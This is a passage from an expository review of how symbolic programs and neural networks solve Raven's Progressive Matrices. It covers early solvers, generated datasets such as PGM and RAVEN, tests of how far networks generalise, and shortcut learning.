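These results support the theory that people differ in how well they manage goals and find abstract rules. However, the programs' errors only approximately matched human errors. Students near the median missed 17% of the easier items and 70% of the harder ones, while FAIRAVEN missed 0% and 90%. The researchers had also derived their rule types from the same test, so the programs' success shows that these rules are enough to solve the items, but not that a program could discover the rules.

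Carpenter and colleagues left out vision because Raven's scores correlate highly with non-visual test scores, so differences in seeing probably explain little of the difference between people. This is reasonable for a theory of individual differences, but seeing the figures may still be hard for a machine.

### Analogy as a match between relations

Yang and Kunda call the use of a fixed list of rules "rule matching", and distinguish it from "rule induction", in which the program builds a rule from the similarities and differences it finds between panels. The two overlap, because a program that builds rules still needs a set of possible parts to build them from. Yang and Kunda also argue that rule matching can generalise, because a short list of rules can cover many items if the panels are described well enough, much as a few rules can generate all the integers.

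The best-known programs of the second kind rely on structure mapping, a theory of analogy that the psychologist Dedre Gentner published in 1983. According to this theory, people understand an analogy by lining up two situations so that the relations within them match, even if the parts look different. In Evans's problem, the rectangle in A corresponds to the Z in C because each is inside another shape.

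The structure-mapping engine is a program that carries out this alignment. Its input is a description of the objects in each situation and the relations between them. Gentner and Forbus (2025) report that researchers used to write most of these descriptions by hand, but that in the past two decades other programs, including vision systems, have usually produced them.

*Modeling Visual Problem Solving as Analogical Reasoning* (Lovett and Forbus, 2017) applied the method to Raven's test. Its model compares two panels, records the differences, and can then compare those differences with others. Suppose a square gets larger across the top row and a circle gets larger across the middle row. Comparing the panels within each row gives two changes, "the square grows" and "the circle grows", and comparing those changes gives their common element, "the shape grows". If the model cannot match two images,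 it describes them differently and tries again. FAIRAVEN, by contrast, could not recover from a bad first grouping.

Here the programmers supplied the comparison process and a model of vision that describes continuous properties, such as size and position, in qualitative terms. The program worked out the panel descriptions, the correspondences and the rules, so it did more of the perceptual work than the programs of Evans or Carpenter and colleagues.

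Lovett and Forbus found that the model performed as well as human adults. Very different methods can produce the same total score, so it is more informative to compare which items are hard for a program and which are hard for people. Forbus (2020) reviews models that take the same approach to vision in several visual reasoning tasks, and reports that they match people both in accuracy and in which problems are harder. *Modeling Multiple Strategies for Solving Geometric Analogy Problems*, by Lovett and Forbus (2012), reports that their model's strategy switches and working memory load together accounted for most of the variation in how long people took on a classic set of problems.

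A working model also allows experiments that would be impossible on a person. *Spatial Routines for Sketches* (2019) disabled particular operations in models of this kind and noted which problems they could no longer solve. The results suggested which mental operations people might find easy or hard, though only tests on people could confirm this.

### Solving items as pictures

Evidence from psychology and neuroscience suggests that people often use mental imagery on Raven's items. Yang and Kunda introduce mental imagery by noting that most people, when asked how many windows their home has, picture it and count. On a Raven's item, a person might imagine one panel laid over another, or rotate a figure in their mind, without putting any of it into words. *Taking a Look (Literally!) at the Raven's Intelligence Test* cites brain-imaging data suggesting that people with autism may rely especially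 on visual areas of the brain when they take the test. Most earlier programs, however, had reasoned only from descriptions.

*A computational model for solving problems from the Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Kunda, McGreggor and Goel, 2013) describes a program that works on the images directly, without needing to identify a shape as a triangle, for example. In programs of this type, the programmers supply a set of operations on images and a way to measure how similar two images are. The operations include affine transformations, such as rotating, reflecting or stretching an image, and set operations, such as overlaying two images or subtracting one from another. The program finds the operation that best turns one panel into the next, uses it to predict the missing panel, and chooses the answer most similar to the prediction.

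Versions of Kunda and colleagues' program solved between 33 and 38 of the 60 items on the Standard test, where guessing would give about 8.5. A solver can therefore get more than half of the test right without any verbal or logical description of the figures, though this does not show that people solve those items the same way. McGreggor (2014), who presents a related method based on fractals in *Fractals and Ravens*, explicitly makes no claim about human thinking.

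The worked item above can't be solved by image operations alone, because rotating, stretching or overlaying one circle and two squares won't produce three triangles. To see that 1 + 2 = 3, the solver has to ignore what the shapes look like and consider only their number. Yang and Kunda observe that AI researchers tend to treat this kind of abstraction as the mark of an intelligent method, and by that standard the image-based programs would hardly count as intelligent. Since people seem to use imagery too, Yang and Kunda suggest judging a system on both abstraction and imagery.

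## Why machine-learning researchers adopted the test

Programmers had to code much of the early solvers' method by hand. By 2017, neural networks that learned from examples could beat people at recognising faces and transcribing speech. Researchers disagreed about whether such networks could also learn to reason or only picked up superficial statistical patterns. Hoshen and Werman (2017), in *The IQ of Neural Networks*, pointed out that recognising faces and speech is not a direct test of intelligence, and gave their networks IQ-style questions instead. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *RAVEN*, trace this idea to the AI pioneer Allen Newell, who proposed in 1973 that researchers build a single program to take a standard intelligence test.

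### What the matrices offered

A matrix item requires almost no language and no factual knowledge, which reduces the influence of schooling when people take the test. When machines take it, the lack of language also removes a source of hints. Zhang and colleagues compare the matrices with visual question answering, in which a program answers a written question about a picture. A question such as "What colour is the cup?" directs the program to the cup, whereas a matrix item does not indicate which figures or attributes matter.

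Researchers still want tests of reasoning that rely little on language. *Multimodal Models Can See, But Can They Think?* (2026) describes Raven's test as the main inspiration for benchmarks that try to limit shortcuts through language. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) criticises MMMU, a set of expert-level questions from dozens of disciplines, for posing its problems mainly in words, which makes it hard to separate visual reasoning from language skill.

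Some AI researchers used school exams instead of matrices. However, a wrong answer to a question about why ice floats may come from poor reasoning or from never having learned about density. Davis (2014), in *The Limitations of Standardized Science Tests as Benchmarks for Artificial Intelligence Research*, also argued that a good mark could hide large gaps in a program's knowledge, because exam writers don't ask about things that are obvious to people but that a program may not know. Davis still thought science exams a better goal for AI than the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because they involve more fundamental knowledge and deeper reasoning. Barrett and colleagues chose matrices because they wanted to measure how well a system generalises from what it has learned, whereas exam-based tests mostly measure how much it knows.

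The simplicity of the figures also appealed to researchers. Zhang and colleagues wanted items that were easy to see but hard to reason about, so they used grey shapes with sharp outlines, none of which hides another. Ideally, a wrong answer would then point to a failure of reasoning. But simple figures can still be hard to tell apart. DeepMind's items use ten shades of grey and ten sizes, and Barrett and colleagues cut these to four clearly distinct values in the samples they printed for human readers. Their best network also had trouble with small differences in size. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) observe in *VRIQ* that a score alone does not show whether a system failed to see the figures or failed to reason about them.

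Researchers also adopted the test because of its reputation. Zhang and colleagues cite the 1984 map of ability tests, which has Raven's near the centre, and argue that visual question answering needs only skills from the edge of the map. Barrett and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the matrices can distinguish even between highly educated people. This evidence, which consists of correlations between people's scores, is a good reason to try the test on machines, but it cannot show what a machine's score measures.

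Researchers also needed a large supply of puzzles. Yang and Kunda put the number of Raven's original items at about 100, while networks may need millions. A computer program can produce that many by combining rules at random, and because the rules behind each puzzle are known, nobody has to mark the answers by hand. *TACIT Benchmark*, which also generates its puzzles by program, lists adjustable difficulty and exact reproducibility as further advantages.

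Finally, a researcher who controls the generator can decide exactly how the test items differ from the training items. Suppose a network trains on items in which the number or size of the shapes increases, but never their shade, and is then tested only on items in which the shade gets steadily darker. Success would be evidence that the network has learned the general idea of an increase, because one that had only learned to count shapes would fail. Barrett and colleagues argued that, because networks memorise so well, using such tests on machines is justified only if researchers also examine carefully how far the learning generalises.

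### Generators built for people

Psychologists also wanted to generate items automatically, because they needed new ones for people who take a test repeatedly, for online tests whose items soon leak, and for adaptive tests, which choose each question based on previous answers. Writing items by hand was slow, and up to half could fail quality checks.

The first generator that Yang and Kunda describe was a written procedure that people followed without a computer. In 1986, Hornke and Habon hired university students to carry it out. For each item, the students chose one or two rules from a list of eight, then decided whether each rule ran along the rows or down the columns and how to combine the rules in a panel. Two rules could govern separate figures, different parts of one figure, or different attributes of one figure, such as its size and shade. The students produced 648 items. When other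 people took them, the choices in the procedure accounted for about 40% of the differences in difficulty.

The Sandia Matrix Generation Software, which Matzen and colleagues described in 2010, generates items that imitate the 3×3 items of the Standard test. In some, an attribute such as size or shading changes along the rows, columns or diagonals. In others, the solver combines figures by a logical operation such as AND or XOR. College students took the Standard test and items from a bank of 840 generated ones, and the two sets were very similar in difficulty overall. Małkiński and Mańdziuk add that this held for generated items with one or two rules, while those with more rules were generally harder than Raven's.

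Wang and Su (2015), in *Automatic Generation of Raven's Progressive Matrices*, looked for a more general method. They described each figure by fifteen attributes and wrote every rule as a logical statement about the values of one attribute across a row. If the three values are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the rule takes one of three forms:

- **Each value determines the next:** x₂ = f(x₁) and x₃ = f(x₂), as in a progression.
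- **The first two determine the third:** x₃ = f(x₁, x₂), where f is AND, OR or XOR.
- **The values form a fixed set:** x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the same three values in every row, in any order.

Wang and Su also defined what makes an item valid. It must have at least one rule, and exactly one answer must satisfy all its rules. A solver who misses any rule must be left with at least two possible answers, so nobody can be certain of the right one without finding every rule. The program meets this last condition by altering copies of the correct answer so that each breaks one rule and satisfies the rest. The program took less than four milliseconds per item on average.

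Wang and Su wanted to supply people with fresh items for practice and exams, so they tested their generated items on 24 volunteers from their university. Each person had 30 minutes for 30 items from the Advanced test and another 30 minutes for 30 generated items. Wang and Su found the two sets "statistically indistinguishable", but their standard was loose for the hardest items. To decide how large a difference in error rates to ignore, they split the Advanced items at random into halves and measured how much people's error rates on the halves differed. For items with three rules, of which they counted only five in the Advanced test, this gave a margin of about 24 percentage points. Even equally difficult sets of items may not measure the same ability.

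The volunteers also tried items with distractions, which are extra figures or changes that follow no rule. The distractions made items with one or two rules significantly harder. Volunteers already made so many errors on items with three rules that any further effect was hard to detect.

### The first networks

Hoshen and Werman trained neural networks on a simpler task than a full matrix. The network received two images and had to choose the next from four options. A shape might, for example, rotate, grow, shrink or change colour from the first image to the second, or another shape might appear. The training set contained 100,000 computer-generated images. A network trained on all the types of change together chose correctly on 92.8% of new items of the same kind. A second type of network generated the next image, but the result was somewhat blurred.

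Hoshen and Werman then gave the multiple-choice network 40 questions from IQ tests used by Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation, and it answered 38 correctly. This score would put a person in the top 5%, and they equated it with an IQ above 127. But they had studied real IQ tests to write realistic training items, and the network had practised on a huge number of these items. They acknowledge that such questions use only a few kinds of change, so people can learn to solve them quickly with experience. Comparing the network with people who had not had this practice is therefore a poor measure of its intelligence. The network also could not take the Advanced Progressive Matrices, because the items did not fit its design. When Barrett and colleagues trained the same type of network on complete matrices, it did poorly.

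### How PGM builds an item

Barrett and colleagues' dataset, Procedurally Generated Matrices or PGM, borrows heavily from Wang and Su's method. The generator describes each rule as a triple [relation, object, attribute]:

- The relation is progression, AND, OR, XOR or distribution of three values.
- The object is either the shapes in a panel or the lines drawn behind them.
- The attribute is size, type, colour, position or number.

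Only 29 of the 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 possible combinations are used, partly because lines vary only in colour and type, and line types have no natural order that could form a progression.

To make an item, the generator picks between one and four triples, then chooses values that obey them. Suppose it picks [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type], and applies both along the rows. The panels in the top row might contain one, two and three shapes. Behind the shapes, the first panel might have a vertical and a diagonal line, and the second a diagonal and a horizontal line. The third must have the vertical and the horizontal line, because each of these appears in exactly one of the first two panels.

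Next, the generator sets the attributes that no triple covers, such as the size and colour of the shapes. It can keep each of them the same throughout the grid, or vary them at random as a distraction. With random values, the top row might have one small black star, then two large pale circles, then three medium-sized grey squares, and the solver has to realise that only the number matters. The generator avoids random values that would accidentally create another rule. Finally, it draws each panel as an image of 80 by 80 pixels, and these images are the network's only input.

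Barrett and colleagues made eight versions of PGM, which differ in how the test items relate to the training items. In one version, they kept seven of the 29 triples out of training. Each version has 1.42 million items, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk note that this size often makes it impractical to evaluate many networks on the dataset.

### RAVEN and the count of rules

Zhang and colleagues saw another problem with PGM's size. They argued that, with so many items and so little variety, a network might appear to reason when it was only fitting patterns in the data. They made their own dataset, RAVEN, which is much smaller but more varied. Its 70,000 items are divided equally among seven layouts. A panel may have a single shape in the centre, a 2×2 or 3×3 grid of shapes, two shapes side by side or one above the other, or a large shape with either one shape or a small grid inside it.

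The last four layouts have two components, such as the left and right shapes, and each component follows its own rules. The generator assigns a rule to each of four properties: type, size, colour, and either number or position. Each rule can be constant, progression, arithmetic or distribution of three values. Two other properties, such as the angle of a shape, can vary freely as distractions.

| | PGM | RAVEN |
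|---|---|---|
| Training items | 1.2 million | 42,000 |
| Average rules per item, by each dataset's own count | 1.37 | 6.29 |
| Layouts, as Zhang and colleagues count them | 3 | 7 |
| Direction of the rules | Rows or columns | Rows only |
| Published human score | None | 84% |

PGM and RAVEN count rules differently, so their averages of 1.37 and 6.29 do not show that RAVEN is more than four times as complex. RAVEN counts "the size stays constant" as a rule, whereas PGM does not count an attribute that stays the same throughout the grid. RAVEN also counts the rules for each component separately. Its three layouts with one component always have four rules and its four layouts with two components always have eight, so the average is (3 × 4 + 4 × 8) / 7 = 6.29. This average would be lower if constant attributes did not count.

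Zhang and colleagues also wrote a search program that received a symbolic description of every panel and the possible rules. It chose the answer that satisfied the most rules and solved every item, which confirmed that each item has only one fully correct answer. The result also showed that little work remains once someone has described the figures and listed the rules, as the programmers of the early solvers did. To make the wrong answers, Zhang and colleagues followed Wang and Su in changing one attribute of the correct answer, a method that later turned out to reveal which answer was correct.

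### What changed when networks took the test

Networks get far more practice than people do. Someone who took a new 60-item test every day would need almost 55 years to see as many items as a network trained on PGM, and nearly two years to get through RAVEN's 42,000. However, Barrett and colleagues suggest that people may have learned what a progression is before taking the test, by watching plants grow, studying addition or following a bank balance as it earns interest.

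The human test measures whether people can apply what they know from life to unfamiliar puzzles. Barrett and colleagues could not give their networks that everyday experience, so PGM instead measures whether a network can apply what it has learned from one controlled set of puzzles to another. They acknowledge that their networks "were solving a very different problem" from people who take Raven-style tests, and that the networks' solutions are very unlikely to match those of successful human solvers.

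This is also why they published no human baseline for PGM. In their informal trials, experienced solvers could score above 80%, but newcomers "would often fail to answer all the questions", which could mean that they got some wrong or that they got none right. Yang and Kunda take this to mean that the newcomers failed almost all of them, and argue that such results would suit a test of learned skills better than one of eductive ability. The objection is weaker if the newcomers missed only some, but a large advantage for experienced solvers would still be a problem in a test meant for people who have not practised.

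Zhang and colleagues tested college students on RAVEN. The students practised on items with only one rule other than "constant", then attempted more complex ones. The researchers used only items that were easy to see. The students averaged 84%, with a range from 95% on single shapes in the centre to 80% on 3×3 grids. The exact percentages are all multiples of 1/44, so the figure for each layout may rest on as few as 44 answers. The researchers' best network scored about 60%, but they called the comparison "unfair" because the students had not had the network's intensive training.

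*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) criticizes AI benchmarks more generally. Psychologists try to measure broad abilities by giving people many different tasks. AI researchers can also combine many tasks, but if developers know the tasks in advance, they can train a system on each one or build in knowledge that helps with it. The system's score may then reflect a collection of specific skills rather than a broad ability. PGM and RAVEN are especially open to this criticism because each contains a single type of puzzle with a short list of rules. Yang and Kunda point out that people can do well across a much wider range of such puzzles after seeing at most a few examples.

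## Generalisation from familiar items to unfamiliar ones

A network trained on a million matrix items will probably do well on more items of the same kind, but it may be unable to apply the same rules to items of a different kind. Barrett and colleagues made the eight versions of PGM, which they call regimes, to measure this.

### What can be new about a test item

Suppose a network has trained on items in which the number of shapes rises along each row, and on others in which the lines follow XOR. A test item could be unfamiliar in several ways:

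- It could follow the same rules with different pictures.
- It could combine two rules that the network has only met separately.
- It could apply a known rule to a new attribute, so that the shapes get steadily darker instead of more numerous.
- It could contain values outside the trained range, such as shapes larger than any in training.

In PGM's neutral regime, the test items use the same rules as the training items but different pictures. Two other regimes test new combinations of rules. Each rule is written as a triple, such as [progression, shape, number]. In the held-out triple pairs regime, every item has at least two triples. Of the 400 possible pairs of triples, 360 appear in training and the other 40 appear only in the test. The held-out attribute pairs regime reserves four of the 20 possible pairs of attributes for the test, so a network might train on rules about size and on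 rules about type, but never on both in the same item.

Three regimes test whether a network can apply a known rule to a new attribute. In the held-out triples regime, seven of the 29 triples appear only in the test. For example, the training set might include XOR on line type and other rules on shape size, but not XOR on shape size. The held-out line type and held-out shape colour regimes are stricter, because no training item has any rule about the held-out attribute. In the shape colour regime, the shapes in a training item either have the same shade throughout the grid or vary in shade at random.

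The last two regimes test new values of size and colour, each of which has ten possible values. In the interpolation regime, the network trains on every second value and the test uses the values in between. In the extrapolation regime, it trains on the lower half of the range and the test uses the upper half. Every item in both regimes has a rule about size or colour, so every test item requires the network to apply a rule to new values.

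### The Wild Relation Network

The standard image networks of 2018 did badly even in the neutral regime. Most were convolutional networks, which scan an image for small local patterns. A simple convolutional network scored 33.0%, and ResNet-50, a much deeper one, scored 42.0%. Barrett and colleagues designed the Wild Relation Network (WReN) with a structure that favours comparisons between panels, which they thought might improve performance.

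WReN places one of the eight answer panels in the gap, which gives a complete grid of nine panels. A small convolutional network turns each panel into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and attaches a label for the panel's position. A second network compares the panels two at a time and produces a vector for each pair. WReN adds these vectors together, and a third network turns the total into a score for the answer. After repeating this for all eight answers, WReN chooses the one with the highest score. The formula is

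sₖ = f_φ( Σ g_θ(y, z) ), summed over all y and z in Xₖ

Here sₖ is the score of answer k. The set Xₖ contains nine vectors, eight for the context panels and one for answer k, and y and z are any two of them. The network g, with weights θ, compares a pair, and the network f, with weights φ, turns the sum into a score.

WReN applies the same function g to every pair of panels, so it does not have to learn separately how to compare the top two and the bottom two. It then sums the outputs of g. Because order does not affect a sum, WReN needs the position labels to tell whether two panels share a row. Rules such as XOR involve three panels, so the function f has to recover them from the sum of pairwise comparisons.

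WReN scored 62.6% in the neutral regime. Part of its improvement over the standard ResNet came from scoring each answer separately, because a version of ResNet that did this reached 48.0%. The rest may come from comparing pairs of panels. On items with a single triple, WReN scored 80.1% when the rule was about the number of shapes, but 26.4% when it was about their size. Removing the distractions raised its overall score to 78.3%.

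### How well it generalised

The table shows WReN's results from 2018. The validation items are new to the network but follow the same rules as the training items, so the difference between the two columns indicates how much performance drops when the test departs from the training.

| Regime | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Interpolation | 79.0% | 64.4% |
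| Held-out triple pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Held-out triples | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Extrapolation | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Held-out line type | 59.5% | 14.4% |
| Held-out shape colour | 59.1% | 12.5% |

Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores across regimes, because the items may differ in difficulty as well as in novelty. For example, every item in the two regimes for new combinations has at least two triples. In the neutral regime, WReN scored 68.5% on items with one triple but 51.1% on items with two. The interpolation and extrapolation regimes use half as many sizes and shades in training, which makes the training items easier. This may be why WReN scored higher on the interpolation test than on the neutral one, even though interpolation requires more generalisation.

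The drop from validation to test within each regime is a fairer measure than the test score alone. WReN's score fell by 19.5 points on new pairs of attributes and by 22.0 points on new pairs of triples, so it coped about equally well with both, although the test scores are far apart. It had learned to combine rules rather than simply memorising each combination as a separate pattern.

The drop in score can also mislead, because a score has little room to fall below chance. Extrapolation has the largest drop, 52.1 points, and Barrett and colleagues call it the worst case of generalisation. But on held-out shape colour, WReN lost its entire advantage over guessing. A network that saw only the answer panels matched WReN's scores on held-out shape colour and line type, so neither score is evidence that WReN used the grid.

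### Training on explanations

Barrett and colleagues also trained WReN to identify the rules behind each item. The output, which they called a symbolic explanation, is a string of twelve zeros and ones. Two positions stand for shapes and lines, five for the attributes and five for the relations. If an item has the triples [progression, shape, number] and [XOR, line, type], the correct string has ones for shape, line, number, type, progression and XOR. The string does not record that progression applies to number and XOR to type.

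During training, the algorithm reduces the total error

L_total = L_target + βL_meta-target

where L_target is the error in the answer, L_meta-target is the error in the string, and β is the weight given to the string. Barrett and colleagues set β to 10 for this training and to 0 for the ordinary kind.

Training on explanations raised WReN's neutral score from 62.6% to 76.9%, and its score on new pairs of triples from 41.9% to 56.3%. It hardly affected the scores on new attributes. Małkiński and Mańdziuk collected results that show a similar pattern for two later networks, MXGNet and the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL). MXGNet learns which groups of panels are worth comparing, and SCL processes different parts of each panel's description separately. Each cell in the table gives the test accuracy without and then with training on explanations.

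| Regime | WReN | MXGNet | SCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6 → 76.9% | 66.7 → 89.6% | 85.6 → 87.1% |
| Interpolation | 64.4 → 67.4% | 65.4 → 84.6% | 55.8 → 56.0% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9 → 56.3% | 43.3 → 64.2% | 64.5 → 76.6% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2 → 51.7% | 33.6 → 69.3% | 40.8 → 79.6% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0 → 20.1% | 19.9 → 20.2% | 27.0 → 23.0% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2 → 15.5% | 18.9 → 18.4% | 17.3 → 19.8% |
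| Held-out line type | 14.4 → 16.4% | 16.7 → 16.8% | 15.1 → 14.1% |
| Held-out shape colour | 12.5 → 13.0% | 16.6 → 15.6% | 12.7 → 12.6% |

All three networks became much better at combining familiar rules in new ways. None improved by more than four points in the bottom four rows, where the rule applies to something new or the values lie outside the trained range. The explanations did help WReN learn the training rules in these regimes. In the shape colour regime, for example, its validation score rose from 59.1% to 85.2% while its test score stayed close to chance.

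WReN answered 87.4% of the items correctly when its explanation string was right and 34.8% when it was wrong. Identifying the relation mattered most, with 86.8% correct answers when that part was right and 32.1% when it was wrong. This does not prove that WReN used the explanation to find the answer, because it produces the two together and an easy item makes both more likely to be right.

How well the method works also depends on how the string encodes the rules. On RAVEN, several groups of researchers found that training on explanations made networks perform worse. Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that a more precise code, with a separate position for each combination of rule and attribute, overcame the problem. On PGM, the precise code raised SCL's score on held-out triples to 30.8%, but lowered its score on held-out attribute pairs to 63.6%, from 79.6% with the original code.

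### Later networks

Convolutional networks can do well on matrices, despite their poor results in 2018. ResNet-50 had received all sixteen panels stacked like the colour channels of a photograph, so its first layer mixed pixels from different panels. Rel-Base, a network from 2020, first encodes each panel separately and then processes the nine encodings together to identify relations between them, using ordinary convolutional layers for both steps. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, it scored 85.5% in PGM's neutral regime, 23 points more than WReN, without WReN's more computationally intensive comparison of every pair. Its score on extrapolation was only 22.1%.

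SCL also encodes the panels separately. It then splits each encoding into groups of numbers and applies the same small network to every group, so that what it learns about one attribute might carry over to another. *The Scattering Compositional Learner* (Wu, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) reports that SCL developed separate representations of attributes such as colour and size, and that this greatly improved its performance on unseen analogies. SCL has about a ninth as many weights as WReN. However, the table above shows that it still scored close to chance on PGM's held-out attributes, so reusing a small network was not enough for rules to transfer to them.

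A network with a very high neutral score may still generalise poorly. MLRN, a many-layered extension of WReN, scored 98.0% in the neutral regime and 14.9% on extrapolation. Many researchers never ran the harder tests. Of the 32 combinations of network and training method that Małkiński and Mańdziuk list, only nine had results for every regime, and these nine came from four networks. *Learning to reason over visual objects* (2023), which introduced the STSN network, reports results for only three regimes because of the size of the dataset.

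Mondal, Cohen and Webb (2024), in *Slot Abstractors*, designed a network to find relations that do not depend on what the objects look like. It first learns to divide a panel into objects, without anyone labelling them. It then compares the objects' features and passes only the results and the objects' positions to its later layers, so those layers have no direct access to shapes or shades. Mondal and colleagues hoped this would help the network apply its rules to objects it had never seen.

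They compared it with ten other networks, all trained without explanations, although some had results for only a few regimes.

| Regime | Slot Abstractor | Highest score of the 11 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 91.5% | 98.2% (STSN) |
| Interpolation | 91.6% | 91.6% (Slot Abstractor) |
| Held-out triple pairs | 78.3% | 78.3% (Slot Abstractor) |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 63.3% | 63.4% (PredRNet) |
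| Held-out triples | 20.4% | 32.1% (ARII) |
| Extrapolation | 39.3% | 39.3% (Slot Abstractor) |
| Held-out line type | 16.7% | 30.1% (MRNet) |
| Held-out shape colour | 14.3% | 16.9% (MRNet) |

The Slot Abstractor scored 39.3% on extrapolation, more than double WReN's score, though Mondal and colleagues say they would expect people to do much better. The design seems to help with unfamiliar values, perhaps because two large shapes can stand in the same relation as two small ones. It did not help much with rules applied to new attributes.

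Mondal and colleagues also tested their network on four simpler tasks, such as judging whether two objects are the same. They trained it on items made from five characters and tested it on items made from 95 others, and it scored between 91.6% and 96.4%. When they replaced its relational comparison with a standard one that passes on the objects' features, accuracy fell by 16 to 52 percentage points. So a network can learn a relation from a few objects and apply it to very different ones, but this ability did not extend to new attributes in PGM.

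### Writing the rules in advance

A researcher can also write the rules by hand and train a network only to recognise what is in the panels. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*. They assigned a random vector of 512 numbers, each +1 or −1, to every attribute value, such as "square" or a particular shade. To represent a black square, their program multiplies the vectors for "black" and "square" number by number. To represent a black square and a white triangle together, it multiplies each pair and adds the two results. If it added all four vectors instead, the sum would not show which shade belonged to which shape.

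A neural network learns to turn the image of each panel into a vector that combines the vectors of the objects in it. Long random vectors are almost always very different from one another, so the program can find which objects a panel contains by comparing the panel's vector with those of 6,600 possible objects. The program uses the panel's vector to calculate how likely each attribute value is.

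The program checks the rules with more vector arithmetic. To check addition, it represents a quantity v as eᵛ, where e is a fixed random vector. Under a suitable form of vector multiplication, e² times e³ gives e⁵, so a row with two, three and five shapes fits the rule. The program picks the most probable rule for each attribute, predicts the missing panel, and chooses the answer closest to its prediction. The researchers wrote the rules, and training changes only the network that processes the images.

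Hersche and colleagues' program scored 87.7% on RAVEN, 88.1% on I-RAVEN (a version of RAVEN with rebuilt answer sets) and 68.3% on PGM. They also removed individual combinations of rule and attribute, such as the constant rule on type, from the I-RAVEN training items. On items with the missing combination, the program beat two earlier networks by a large margin. The program is useful for solving matrices, but the researchers had supplied the rules for every attribute, so its results are not evidence that a network can learn a general rule from examples.

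The learned part of the system, its vision network, also could not at first recognise an object with an unfamiliar combination of attribute values, even if it had seen each value before. After Hersche and colleagues changed the encoding, it recognised up to 72% of such objects.

### New attributes in RAVEN

The original RAVEN had no regimes for testing whether a network can apply familiar rules to new attributes. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2024), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, added ten regimes to I-RAVEN, with 42,000 training items each. The four main regimes each withhold changes in one attribute, which is position, type, size or colour. In the colour regime, for example, colour is constant within each row of every training item, but in the test items it follows a progression, an arithmetic rule or a distribution of three values. The network can learn all of these rules from the other attributes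 during training.

Małkiński and Mańdziuk tested 13 networks, including SCL and Rel-Base, and trained them all on explanations with the more precise code. SCL had the highest average over the ten regimes, 56.3%. In the four main regimes, it scored 76.7% for position, 65.6% for size, 65.1% for colour and 49.5% for type. Its validation score for type was 95.9%, so it lost nearly half of its accuracy when a familiar rule applied to the types of shapes. No network scored above 41% when a regime withheld two attributes at once.

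The result for position overstates how well SCL generalises, because only three of the seven layouts have room for shapes to change position and the other four contain nothing new. SCL scored at least 93% on those four, but 51.6% on 2×2 grids and 43.4% on 3×3 grids.

These scores are still much higher than those on PGM's held-out attributes. One likely reason is that RAVEN's items have more rules. A network that cannot apply the rule for colour can still use the rules for size and type to eliminate some of the answers. Many PGM items have only one triple, and if that triple is unfamiliar, the network has no other rule to use. SCL could therefore have scored 49.5% for type without applying the rule to type in half the items.

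In *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Li (2025) removed every item with a progression from the I-RAVEN training set, then tested networks on items with progressions. One network, a transformer (the type behind most language models), received a written description of each panel and had to produce a description of the missing one. It had partial success with progressions, choosing the right answer for 47.0% of those items, compared with 92.6% of items with familiar rules. On the simplest layout, it got 96.9% of the individual parts of the description right but only 45.3% of the answers. The answer panels often differ in only one or two parts, so one mistake can make the whole answer wrong.

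Li's test is harder than A-I-RAVEN in one respect, because the network has not been trained on the rule with any attribute and must infer it from the test item. Raven's test makes a similar demand of people. A network that fails Li's test may still be able to transfer a rule it has learned to a new attribute.

### Whether the network has learned the rule

Barrett and colleagues concluded that neural networks can learn to infer and apply abstract principles, "with important caveats". WReN solved new items that required XOR or a progression, so it had learned something more general than particular pictures. But it failed to apply XOR to the colour of shapes after learning it on the colour of lines. A network that had learned the general rule, and could see the relevant attribute, should have been able to do this, because XOR is not specific to lines or shapes.

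In the held-out shape colour regime, WReN may have learned the rule but also learned to ignore the colour of shapes, which never followed a rule in the training items. This explanation is reasonable for that regime but weaker for held-out triples, where WReN trained on other rules about the same attributes and so was less likely to learn to ignore them. It still scored only 19.0% on held-out triples, and the best later result in Mondal and colleagues' comparison was 32.1%.

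A-I-RAVEN provides another test of whether networks fail mainly because they overlook colour. In three of its regimes, colour follows one rule in training and the other rules in the test. When the training rule was progression, networks had to attend to changes in colour, but the best score was 75.6%, compared with 70.0% when colour had been constant in training. When the training rule was arithmetic or a distribution of three values, the best scores were slightly below 70%. If overlooking colour had been the main problem, training on changes in colour should have helped more.

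The evidence suggests that most of these networks learn a rule together with the attribute it applies to, such as "XOR on line type". They can apply it to new pictures and combine it with other rules, but they have much more trouble separating the rule from the attribute. They therefore do more than memorise items, but they don't know the rule in the usual sense.

The claim that people would do better is partly an assumption. Barrett and colleagues write that someone who could apply XOR to the colour of lines would almost certainly be able to apply it to the colour of shapes, but they did not test anyone on the held-out regimes. They also accept that a person who had mastered XOR on colours might not know what it means for sizes. If one panel has small and medium shapes and the next has medium and large ones, the third should have small and large ones, but this is less obvious than a row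 of shapes getting darker. Barrett and colleagues give only one score for each held-out regime, so it is unclear whether WReN failed mostly on the applications that people would also find strange.

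## Correct answers reached without finding the rule

Held-out tests show what a network cannot do with unfamiliar items. High scores on familiar items need checking too, because a network can sometimes pick the right answer without finding the rule. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a regularity that lets a network answer correctly without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

Animals also find shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which rats found their way through a maze by the smell of the paint on its walls. They had seemed to be using subtle differences in the walls' colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. When the experimenters controlled for smell, the rats' apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared.

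Testing on new items does not always expose a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned to use the shapes' location instead of their appearance, so it did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions.

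### Hiding the grid

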